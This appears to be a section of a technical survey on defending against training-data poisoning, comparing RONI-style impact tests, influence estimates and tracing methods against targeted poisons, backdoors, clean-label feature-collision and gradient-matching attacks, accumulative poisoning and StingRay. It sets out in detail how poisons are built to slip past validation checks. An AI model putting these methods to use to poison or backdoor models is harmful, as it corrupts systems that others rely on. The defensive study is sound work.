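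The method sorts the training data once per validation example, and averaging over the examples gives the values for the whole validation set. Jia and colleagues ran their methods on datasets of up to 10 million points. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, later changed the performance measure to better reflect the classifier's behaviour. The change required no more computation and improved the detection of mislabelled points on most datasets.

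A defender who plans to deploy a neural network could still use these values, but they are exact only for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Because they depend on nearby inputs, they may not reflect the harm from a point that changes the network's predictions on distant ones.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers usually check such estimates with the linear datamodelling score. They train models on many random subsets of the data, predict each model's result by adding up the estimated effects of the points in its subset, and calculate the rank correlation between predictions and results. A score of 1 means the predictions rank the results perfectly, and 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated. Researchers rarely retrain without one point at a time, because thousands of retrainings would take too much compute, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*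 (2025) points out, and a single point's effect is usually too small to distinguish from noise.

Even these tests are noisy. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on 300 random halves of the dataset, 40 times each. For a typical test image, random differences between runs caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of which 25,000 images to train on. If the images' effects simply add up, the variance between halves is about 12,500 times the square of a typical image's effect, so the variance between runs would be about 43,000 times that square. *RL-IF* (2026) reports the same difficulty for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It retrained 32 times for each subset of 4,096 samples it tested.

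This noise makes the estimates look worse than they are. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise variance to real variance and the researchers average $R$ runs per subset, they measure a correlation of

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 3.43, a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five, so a low score on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to noise. But noise can't explain every low score. Vary and colleagues also tested EK-FAC, a version of influence functions that approximates the Hessian of large networks, on the small language model GPT-2. Its estimates, averaged over ten models, scored 0.464. The noise ratio there was only 0.39, so a perfect method would have scored about 0.96.

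*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) presents a more accurate method that avoids the Hessian and the assumption that training reached a minimum. It records a training run and works backwards through it step by step, calculating exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have changed the final loss. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, the method's predictions had an average correlation of 0.96 with the real losses, compared with 0.25 for the older methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than guessing.

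The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which try to predict the average over many training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and data order, and predicted how different training data would have changed that one run. A defender who will retrain with different random settings cares about the average, and would have to repeat the calculation for several runs to estimate it.

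This method takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each quantity measured. Measuring thousands of separate predictions would therefore take a great deal of compute, but RONI needs only the average validation loss. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one backward pass can measure any weighted sum of losses, which includes an average. A defender could therefore score every training point against the whole validation set with the compute of a few training runs.

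The method works only if a small change in the data's weights has a smooth effect on the result, which isn't true of many standard training procedures. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first often fixes this, but then the scores leave out any influence the data had during those steps. The predictions also became less accurate when the researchers removed 20% of the data instead of 1%.

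For screening, a bigger concern is that these tests use random subsets. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, and a method can predict their combined effect well while misjudging a few unusual ones, as poisons are likely to be. The methods also generally assume that a group's effect is about the sum of its members' effects, according to *Bergson* (2026), the documentation for a library of such methods. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that groups of points can interact in different ways and still produce identical individual scores. So poisons that do harm only in combination could all get scores near zero.

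Most of these estimates also have settings to choose, such as the amount of damping. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the standard accuracy measures typically require retraining the model hundreds or thousands of times, which is impractical for choosing settings. A defender who adopted an estimate to avoid retraining may therefore have no practical way to measure its accuracy.

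A reasonable compromise is to use the estimate to choose which points to test by retraining. If a defender scores 10,000 candidates and runs RONI with five trials on only the 200 that look worst, the number of trainings falls from 50,005 to 1,005. At an hour each, they take six weeks instead of 5.7 years. But any poison outside the worst 200 is accepted untested, and an attacker who knows the scoring method can try to design poisons that score well.

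## Why targeted poisons and backdoors pass a validation test

A candidate's score depends on the model's predictions on the validation set $V$, whether the defender retrains for every candidate or only estimates the effect of retraining. An attacker with a narrow goal doesn't need to change any of those predictions.

### Two models that agree on the validation set

Let $f$ be the model trained on the base set and $f'$ the model trained on the base set plus a poison. If the two give identical outputs on every example in $V$, they have the same accuracy, loss and F1 score there. The poison's marginal impact is therefore zero, and no rejection threshold can separate it from a harmless point that also has zero impact. $f'$ could misclassify every input outside $V$ and RONI would still admit the poison.

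Real models rarely agree exactly, but a targeted attack can keep the disagreement tiny. If the attacker changes the output on a share $\beta$ of all inputs and leaves the rest alone, accuracy can't fall by more than $\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01%, or one input in 10,000. Even a completely successful attack then lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. The chance that a random validation set of 1,000 examples contains none of the targeted inputs is

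$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905,$$

so about 90% of the time the defender has nothing to find.

A larger validation set is of limited help. With 30,000 examples, the defender has a 95% chance of including at least one targeted input. But if adding a training example changes the correctness of 0.2% of validation examples, as in the earlier calculation, about 60 will change whether or not the added example is poisoned, and the defender can't tell which of those changes matters. For a true drop of 0.01 percentage points to equal three standard errors, the defender would need 1.8 million validation examples.

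The target can be much bigger than this and still escape notice. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), the attacker relabeled 48 trucks as cars, which was 0.5% of the training set of an audio classifier. The trained model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so accuracy could have fallen by up to 3 points. It may have fallen less because the clean model already got many trucks wrong. A defender who measured accuracy on trucks separately would probably have noticed the attack. Checking each class is easy when there are only a few, but nobody measures accuracy separately for emails from one firm about one bid.

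### Blocking one expected email

In what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack, the attacker tries to make a spam filter block a particular legitimate email. A contractor might, for example, send a customer spam full of a rival's details so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. To test this, they chose a legitimate email at random as the target and simulated an attacker who guessed each of its words with a fixed probability. Each attack email combined the guessed words with the header of a real spam email. They added 300 of these to an inbox of 5,000 messages and repeated the procedure for 20 targets. (They give the attack's share of the inbox as 16%, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets, and a well-informed one kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. Fewer emails had less effect; with 100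 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

The attack can work even if the attacker fails to guess most of the words in the target email, because SpamBayes raises the spam scores of guessed words much more than it lowers the scores of the others. Suppose the rival's name has appeared in 3 of 2,500 legitimate emails and in none of 2,500 spam emails, which gives it a spam score of 0.13. After the filter trains on 300 attack emails containing the name, the score is 0.99. A word the attacker misses becomes slightly less suspicious, because the attack adds spam emails that don't contain it. If that word was in 100 legitimate and 100 spam emails before the attack, its score drops from 0.50 to 0.47.

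After the first version of RONI failed against these emails, the Berkeley group tested the more careful 2010 version against 35 focused attacks at each level of knowledge. The attack emails again made up 1% of the inbox.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets delivered without RONI | Targets delivered with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
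| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

The same test that had rejected every dictionary email rejected 7% of these attack emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words and 25% when the attacker guessed them all. Better-informed attackers were easier to catch because their emails contained more words and so overlapped more with the ordinary mail in the validation set.

RONI rejected 25% of the attack emails and saved a similar share of the targets, 21%. If all the emails in one attack contain the same words, RONI will tend to reject either all of them or none, so it probably saved the targets that resembled ordinary mail and failed to protect the rest. A bid full of unusual product names would be among the least protected targets.

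### Backdoors and clean validation data

A large enough validation set will eventually include a targeted email. Collecting more clean data doesn't help against a backdoor if the attacker picks a trigger that doesn't occur naturally, because none of that data will contain it. In the ideal case, the poisoned and clean models agree on every input without the trigger, which includes all clean validation data.

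Real backdoors can have almost no effect on accuracy on clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, tested one in a model that recognises spoken digits. A short burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes the model classify the digit as the next one up, so that a 4 becomes a 5. The backdoor worked 99.8% of the time, and the model was still 97.7% accurate on clean recordings. When they removed 98.4% of the poison and retrained, accuracy on clean recordings didn't change. They also tested image classifiers, using one altered pixel, four altered pixels or a faint noise pattern as the trigger. These backdoors worked 90.5% of the time on average, and removing most of the poison changed accuracy by 0.1 points.

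Removing nearly all of the poison at once is a far more sensitive test than RONI, which examines one point at a time. If the poison as a whole has no measurable effect on clean accuracy, a defender is unlikely to detect the effect of a single poisoned point.

Early backdoor attacks gave their poisoned examples the wrong labels, so anyone who read the examples would see the errors. Suppose an attacker wants a hate-speech detector to pass any tweet containing a certain phrase. The simple method is to add the phrase to hateful tweets and label them harmless. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) studies adding the phrase only to tweets that really are harmless, so that every label is correct. Researchers generally consider this attack harder to carry out, because the rest of the tweet already fits the label and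 the model learns to rely less on the phrase.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes an attack on vehicles that jointly train a shared model. The attacker changes selected features in 10% of the benign examples without changing their labels, then gives malicious examples the same features so that the model accepts them. The attack succeeded more often as the attacker took over more participants, while accuracy on clean data stayed nearly constant.

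### Correctly labelled poisons for one chosen input

An attacker can't always attach a trigger to the input they want misclassified. For example, someone who wants a face recognition system to misidentify a particular person at a staffed security desk can't put a patch on that person's forehead. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) showed how to cause an error on one unaltered image, using only training images that a person would label correctly.

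Their method, feature collision, exploits the way a neural network processes an image. The early layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer chooses a class based on those features. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can have almost the same features. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a certain fish, the target $t$, as a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary photo of a dog, $b$, and looks for the image

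$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of $x$, and $\beta$ is here just a weight. The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to the original dog. A person labels the result "dog". To fit that label, training has to move the boundary between the classes so that features like these fall on the dog side, and the real fish goes with them.

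Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on a network whose early layers were already trained and frozen, a common arrangement when data are scarce. They trained only the last layer, on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poison image. They repeated this with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. The network misclassified the targets with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, and never by more than 0.4.

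They argue that this makes defences based on a point's measured impact, such as RONI, ineffective. The claim is a little strong for this setting. If the poison only makes correct predictions wrong and never the reverse, a drop of 0.2 points equals three standard errors with about 4,500 validation images, which a determined defender might collect. Whether the poison would then stand out depends on how much an ordinary dog photo changes accuracy when the training set is this small. More strikingly, the poison rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average. The model had changed a great deal, but mostly in directions that did not affect how it classified the test images.

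The frozen layers and small dataset made the attack unusually easy. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit any poison without misclassifying other images. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10, a single poison failed, because the early layers adjusted until the poison's features looked like those of its own class again. They then used 50 poisons made from different photos, each overlaid with the target at 30% opacity, and the network classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The attack worked better on unusual targets, since the classification of an isolated image can change without affecting many others. With airplanes as targets and frogs as poisons, it succeeded on 53% of random airplanes and on 70% of those the network classified with the least confidence.

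Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a method that works much better when the victim trains the whole network from scratch. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, each of which follows the gradient of the training loss downhill. An attacker who could insert the target with the wrong label would add a gradient that pushes the network towards the desired mistake. Their attacker can't do that, but can slightly alter correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points the same way. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients on the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker adjusts the images to minimise

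$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

which is zero when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the training gradient stays well enough aligned with $g_t$ and the steps are small enough, each step of ordinary training also moves the network towards misclassifying the target.

The argument's weak point is that the attacker matches gradients on only one finished network, while gradients change throughout training. In practice, the match carried over to new networks. A network's gradients stayed slightly aligned with the attacker's goal, on average, while it trained on poisoned data, but pointed away from that goal when it trained on clean data.

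On CIFAR-10, the attack altered 500 training images, or 1% of the total, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. It succeeded 90% of the time, compared with about 1% for the feature-collision objective under the same conditions. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos, it altered 0.05% of the images, changing pixel values by at most 8, and succeeded 80% of the time. But the success rates depend heavily on the conditions. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark with the smaller limit of 8, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on the type of network used to make the poisons and 8% of the time on a less similar one.

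Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was usually about 0.1 percentage points lower with the poison than without it, and in one configuration it was slightly higher. A drop of 0.1 points across 500 poisoned images averages 0.0002 points per image. By the earlier formula, detecting the effect of one image at three standard errors would take about 4.5 billion validation examples. Looking for unusual images didn't work much better. In a test with more poison, an outlier filter that discarded 500 images caught 248 poisoned ones, while discarding 500 at random would have caught about 200.

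Feature collision and gradient matching are still in use. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning training data, includes both among its three representative attacks. It also cites evidence that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. That share is smaller than in the ImageNet experiment, but it comes to about 40,000 images.

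*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that published success rates hide how much difficulty varies between targets, because they are averaged over random targets. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, for example, a clean-label attack made the network classify a frog as a deer 38% of the time and a deer as a frog 81% of the time. An attacker with one fixed target may do much worse than the average, but one who can choose among several will probably do better.

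### Testing the inputs an attacker might choose

A defender could add the likely targets to the validation set. The customer in the bid example could write a few realistic bids from each regular supplier and check that the filter still delivers them. The clean and poisoned filters would then disagree on some of those emails, so the defender could tell them apart. Suciu and colleagues tried a version of this called targeted RONI, which the next section describes.

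The defender has to score the likely targets separately, because one bid in a validation set of 1,000 emails can change accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise. It also helps to look at the filter's score instead of its final decision, since one attack email may not be enough to get the bid blocked. In the example of the rival's name, a single attack email raises the name's spam score from 0.13 to 0.30. Every other word the attacker guessed also gets a higher score, so the bid's overall score may well rise noticeably even if the filter still delivers it.

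A single poison's effect is harder to detect in a neural network. The single CIFAR-10 poison failed even on its own target, so a defender who tests candidates one at a time might see no harm on the image under attack. To see the harm, the defender would have to add many of the poisons at once.

All this requires knowing the attacker's target. Some defenders can make a good guess. For example, a bank knows which payees matter, and an antivirus company knows which programs its customers need. But in an example from Geiping and colleagues, the attacker wants one particular piece of luggage to pass a scanner, and the defender has never seen that luggage.

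For backdoors, the equivalent is to add triggers to validation examples while keeping their true labels, so that a stop sign with a coloured patch is still labelled a stop sign. This works if the defender guesses the trigger, or something close enough to activate it, but there are many possible triggers. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 46 billion ways to choose four of them, even before choosing their colours. Some defences instead try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, but Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that many of these assume a particular kind of data, such as images.

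### Tracing a suspicious prediction back to its training data

Hammoudeh and Lowd work in the opposite direction from RONI, starting from a prediction and identifying which training points produced it. They reason that an attacker who can add only a few points needs each one to have a strong effect on the target. Most predictions depend weakly on many training points, so a prediction that depends strongly on an unusually large group of them is suspicious.

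Influence functions and similar estimates often fail to find such a group, though they should be able to. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed this with a deliberately easy case. They trained networks on 10,000 photos of frogs and airplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros more or less at random, while those trained with them always classified new zeros as "airplane", so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four standard estimates they tried consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential training images, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

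The cause is that the network learns the zeros quickly and becomes very confident about them. Their loss is then close to zero, and so is their gradient. The standard estimates multiply by the size of the gradient and therefore treat these points as unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd's fix is to keep only the gradient's direction. They save the network at several moments during training, called checkpoints, and score each training point $z$ by

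$$\text{GAS}(z) = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b} \cos\big(g_t(z),\, g_t(\hat z)\big),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of the training steps at checkpoint $t$, $b$ is the number of examples used in each step, and $g_t(\hat z)$ is the gradient on the suspicious input, with the network's own final prediction as its label. If the prediction is the attacker's chosen mistake, this is the gradient that *Witches' Brew* tries to match. The alignment that makes the attack work is thus also what gives the poisons away.

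To find a target among many inputs, the defender calculates these scores for each input and checks whether the highest are unusually far from the rest. After confirming that a prediction is wrong, the defender removes the most influential training points and retrains the network, repeating both steps until the prediction changes.

They tested it on the two kinds of backdoor described above and on two targeted poisoning attacks. One used 50 altered film-review snippets among about 67,000 to make a language model misclassify a chosen phrase. The other, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), extends feature collision to networks whose exact features the attacker doesn't know. This attack surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons, 50 in this test.

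| Attack | Poison in training data | Attack success before | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 1% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoors | 1.5% | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 0.07% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 0.2% | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

Attack success on the chosen target always falls to zero because the procedure doesn't stop until the prediction changes. A more informative result is that it removes little clean data, whereas an earlier defence designed for the clean-label image attack discarded 4.3%. Tracing a single triggered recording also cut the speech backdoor's success on all triggered recordings from 100% to 4.7%.

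These figures assume that the defender already has the target. For three of the attacks, the defender could pick it out from other inputs almost perfectly. For the clean-label image attack, the true target usually ranked first.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested their method against an attacker who knows it and designs poisons to have low scores. The target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28. But the extra calculation used so much memory that they had to limit this attacker to fewer poisons and a simpler approximation of training, so an attacker with better hardware might do more damage.

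Tracing works without a clean validation set or a guess about the trigger, but the inputs the defender analyses must include the targeted one. A backdoor that nobody has used yet leaves no prediction to trace, so the defender may have to wait for the first attack. Someone must also confirm that the traced prediction is wrong, because if it is right, the procedure will delete useful training data until the network gets it wrong. An attacker could provoke such deletions, and Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest limiting how much the procedure may remove before a person steps in.

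They list three kinds of attack that could still get through. Poisons might have no more influence on the target than clean points do, which their adaptive attacker tried to achieve. Poisons might make up so much of the data, perhaps 10%, that they no longer look unusual, and the vehicle attack above altered 10% of the benign examples. Or there might be too few poisons to form a suspicious group, as with the single dog photo Shafahi and colleagues used. Flagging smaller groups would not easily solve this, because neural networks often learn rare but legitimate cases from one or two examples.

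The contractor's customer may never see the rival's blocked bid, because it is in the spam folder, where few people look. The customer may conclude that the rival never sent one.

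## Attacks that keep each point's impact below the threshold

A targeted poison can pass RONI because it hardly changes the model's predictions on the validation set. An attacker who wants to raise the overall error rate has to change those predictions, but may still get through because RONI limits only the harm each candidate does when tested, not the combined harm of all the admitted points.

### The attacker's problem

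Let $A$ be a set of at most $m$ poisons, and let $H(T \cup A)$ be the harm from a model trained on the base set and all of them. For an indiscriminate attack, the harm could be the error rate on future mail. For a targeted one, it could be 1 if the model misclassifies the chosen email and 0 otherwise. An attacker who knows the base set, the validation set and the threshold has to solve

$$\max_{A}\; H(T \cup A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |A| \le m \;\text{ and }\; P_V(T \cup \{x\}) - P_V(T) \ge -\tau \;\text{ for every } x \in A.$$

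The constraint applies to each poison separately, even though the harm depends on the whole set. The simplest way to exploit this is to spread the harm over many poisons. If their effects add up, $m$ poisons can lower performance by as much as $m\tau$. With a threshold of 0.3 percentage points, 20 poisons could lower it by up to 6 percentage points.

The attacker can also offset the harm with a benefit. If a poison makes the filter misclassify eight validation emails that the attacker wants blocked, but also corrects its errors on eight others, the poison's marginal impact is zero. Or the attacker can use poisons that cause harm only in combination.

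Koh and colleagues worked on a similar problem for filters that remove outliers. Even that problem was too hard to solve exactly, because the attacker must work out which model the defender would learn from each possible set of poisons. In one of their shortcuts, they first chose a model with high error on the test data and low error on the training data, then looked for points that would lead the defender to learn it. They also showed that, for some common two-class linear classifiers, copies of two distinct points can do as much damage as a more varied attack.

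They didn't test RONI, whose constraint takes more computation for the attacker to check because it involves retraining. But if the defender tests every candidate against the same base set, all copies of a point get the same score, apart from noise, so an attacker who finds one point that passes can submit it many times.

### Small losses that add up

For an organisation that screens mail every week, the obvious baseline for testing each candidate email is the current filter, which has trained on everything admitted so far. Suppose this filter is 95% accurate, the threshold is a loss of 0.15 percentage points, and an attacker sends emails that each lower its accuracy by 0.1 points. The first email passes, and the retrained filter's slightly lower accuracy becomes the baseline for the next test. After 100 such emails, the filter is 85% accurate, although no test measured a loss of more than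 0.1 points.

The defender can prevent this by keeping the original performance, $P_0$, as a fixed baseline and setting a limit $\lambda$ on the total loss. If $S$ is all the data admitted so far, the defender admits $x$ only if it passes the usual test and

$$P_V(S \cup \{x\}) \ge P_0 - \lambda.$$

With a limit of 0.5 percentage points, the defender admits five of the attacker's emails and refuses the sixth. The total loss is also easier to distinguish from measurement noise than the loss from one email.

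A cumulative limit can still miss damage that is offset by improvements from honest mail. If honest mail raises accuracy by 3 percentage points over the same period, the attacker can do 3.5 points of damage before reaching the limit. The defender could raise the baseline whenever accuracy improves, but then lucky measurements would raise it too. If retraining noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the best of 100 independent measurements will be about 0.5 points too high on average, which is as large as the limit itself.

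The limit also doesn't identify which points are poisoned. Once the total loss reaches 0.5, the defender rejects every candidate that reduces held-out performance at all, including clean ones, while the five poisoned points stay in the training data. That might be enough for an attacker who wants to stop the filter from learning.

Harm can also arrive suddenly, after performance has looked normal for a long time. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that keeps learning from a stream of data. The attacker slightly alters the incoming training images to make the model sensitive to one later batch, called the trigger batch, while keeping any rise in validation loss within a set tolerance. Normally, a training step that lowers the loss on one batch also tends to lower it on the validation set, because the two gradients point in roughly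 the same direction. The attack gradually pushes the trigger batch's gradient and the validation gradient in opposing directions, so that learning from the trigger batch makes the model worse on the validation set.

On CIFAR-10, training on a poisoned batch without this preparation lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, from 83.4%. With preparation, accuracy was still 80.0% just before the trigger batch and fell to 71.1% just after it. When the attacker could alter the model's updates directly instead of the images, the drop was much larger, with one step on a completely clean batch lowering accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7%.

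The attacker needs a lot of access. Pang and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the model's parameters throughout training, can adjust the poison in response, and knows the trigger batch in advance. In most of the image tests, the attacker also altered every image in each batch. In a separate comparison, altering only 10% of the images reduced the final drop from about 12 percentage points to about 6.

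The attack is designed to beat a monitor that reacts only after the model has changed. A defender who first trains a copy of the model on each batch would notice the drop in performance and could refuse the batch. But if the batch that triggers the drop is clean, refusing it discards harmless data and leaves the model as fragile as before. The defender would have to go back to an earlier version of the model and retrain it without some of the recent batches, testing them in groups.

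### Harm that appears only in combination

Joint harm is easy to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier. Suppose a spam filter gives each new email the majority label of the three most similar emails in its training data. The attacker's rival is about to email a bid, and the three training emails most similar to it are all legitimate. The attacker adds emails labelled "spam" that are even more similar to the bid.

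| Poisons in the training data | Labels of the three nearest emails | Label of the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 legitimate | Legitimate |
| 1 | 2 legitimate, 1 spam | Legitimate |
| 2 | 1 legitimate, 2 spam | Spam |
| 3 | 3 spam | Spam |

If the attacker sends two poisoned points and the defender tests each one separately against the original base set, neither changes the bid's label on its own. Both therefore pass, even if the bid is in the validation set, but training on both causes the bid to be blocked.

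The defender can catch the second poison by adding the first to the base set before testing the second. The second poison then flips the bid from legitimate to spam, which is obvious if the defender scores the bid separately. But the first poison stays in the training data, so one more spam vote is enough to misclassify the bid. If a genuine spam email resembling the bid arrives next, it will also flip the bid's label, and the defender will reject it.

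Another option is to train on everything and then remove one email at a time. With two poisons, removing either one restores the bid's correct label, but with three, removing one leaves two spam neighbours and the bid stays blocked. An attacker who sends three poisons can therefore pass both a test that adds one email to clean data and one that removes one email from the full dataset. Adding one of these poisons does harm only when the base set already contains exactly one of the other two. The Data Shapley value covers that case because it averages over base sets of every size. If the validation set is just the bid and the honest emails are always present, each of the three poisons gets a value of −1/3.

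A finer measure of performance can also help. If the defender records the share of the three neighbours with the correct label, the first poison already lowers the bid's score from 1 to 2/3. This would not catch poisons that have no effect until others arrive.

Statisticians have studied a related problem, called masking, in which one outlier hides the effect of another. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) cites a discussion of it from 1980. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show how such interactions arise in a regression with one slope. If $x_i$ is a point's input and $r_i$ is its vertical distance from the fitted line, removing a set of points $S$ changes the slope by

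$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}.$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the removed points' contributions. The bottom shrinks with each removal, which increases the effect of the other removals. Suppose the squared inputs of the whole dataset add up to 100, and two of the points each have a squared input of 40 and contribute 2 to the top. Removing one of them changes the slope by 2/60, or about 0.03. Removing both changes it by 4/20, or 0.2, which is six times as much.

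A defender can't find such groups by starting with the most influential single point and adding others one by one. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points in which the most influential point isn't in the most influential group of three. Checking every group quickly becomes impractical. At a microsecond per group, checking all groups of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days, and all groups of 11 about 4.5 years. Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast method that always identifies the most influential group for this kind of regression, but it depends on the formula above, so it doesn't carry over to neural networks.

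With 10,000 candidates, there are about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, so testing random groups is more practical than testing them all. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) proposes measuring each point's influence against many random subsets, in the hope that some contain no other influential points. That works when there are few poisons. A random half of the data has about a 1 in 32 chance of containing none of five poisons, so among a few hundred subsets, several will be clean. With 300 poisons among 10,000 points, even a subset of 100 points has only a 5% chance of being clean, and a model trained on 100 points may behave very differently from the final one.

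For the bid, the defender wants subsets that contain another poison, and random halves work well for this. With two poisons, half of the subsets used to test one will contain the other, so the bid's label will flip about half the time. Larger combinations are harder to find. If the filter used nine neighbours and the attacker sent only the five poisons needed to outvote the rest, just 1 in 16 random halves would contain all four of the others.

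### StingRay

Suciu and colleagues designed StingRay, a targeted attack whose poisons have little individual impact and do little damage to overall performance. In one of their examples, an attacker wants the Android malware detector Drebin to accept a malicious app. The attacker collects harmless apps that are already similar to the malicious one and gives each a different selection of a few more of its features, such as permission to read the user's contacts. None of the altered apps looks much like the malicious app, but from all of them together the detector learns to treat the malicious app's features as signs of a harmless app.

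The attacker screens the poisons before using them. First, the attacker estimates each poison's impact by training small models with and without it, and discards those with too large an effect. This corresponds to the constraint in the attacker's problem. The main text describes the effect as a change in the model's loss, while the appendix describes it as a change in the model's prediction on the target. Second, the attacker trains a private copy of the detector on all the poisons to check that together they flip the target without lowering overall performance too much.

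The attacker doesn't choose the labels, so the altered apps must still pass as harmless. Suciu and colleagues built thousands of these apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. Among the 11,847 apps whose original labels were still up to date, 89% kept the label "harmless".

They tried StingRay on three other systems: a classifier for CIFAR-10 photos, a predictor of which software flaws hackers would exploit, and a predictor of which organisations would suffer a data breach. The exploit predictor learned partly from Twitter, so the attacker posted misleading tweets about known flaws. In these tests, the attacker knew everything about the system. The last three columns of the table show how many of the successful attacks each defence corrected.

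| System | Attacks that succeeded | Average number of poisons | RONI | Targeted RONI | Micro-models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 70% | 16 | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Malware | 50% | 77 | 0% | 15% | Rejected all data |
| Exploits | 6% | 7 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Data breaches | 34% | 18 | Timed out | 20% | 55% |

The attack on the exploit predictor rarely succeeded because the attacker couldn't change the features that came from vulnerability databases. Micro-models, the voting defence for intrusion detectors, did best on data breaches, where many features describe changes over time. They corrected nothing on exploits and cut the predictor's performance to a third of its original level.

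Targeted RONI assumes the defender has discovered one misclassified input, the target, and wants to find the training points that caused the error. The defender trains models on several small subsets of the training data and keeps only the subsets whose models classify the target correctly. To test a candidate point, the defender adds it to each of these subsets, retrains, and rejects the point if the share of new models that misclassify the target is above a threshold. The defender repeats the procedure with lower and lower thresholds, leaving out the points already rejected.

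Even with the right target, targeted RONI corrected fewer than half of the attacks. Changing the malware detector's prediction took 77 poisons on average, so a single poison usually had too little effect to change it, even in a small model. Targeted RONI did better on the exploit predictor, where the attacker used few poisons and each needed a larger effect. But it also rejected so much useful data that performance fell to 67% of its original level.

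Suciu and colleagues gave ordinary RONI no clean validation set, which put it at some disadvantage in the comparison. A clean set would probably not have helped much, because the attacks on malware, exploits and data breaches left overall performance at 98% or more of its original level with all the poisons present. One poison's share of that loss would be tiny.

A group test on the target should work better than either version of RONI. If the defender removes all of one developer's apps from the training data and the model then flags the malicious app again, those apps are worth inspecting. Suciu and colleagues didn't try this, and it would fail if the attacker submitted every app under a different developer name. The defender also needs a target to test. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* uses a clean model's training history to identify, before an attack, which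 inputs are easiest to poison. A defender could run a separate group test for each of those inputs.

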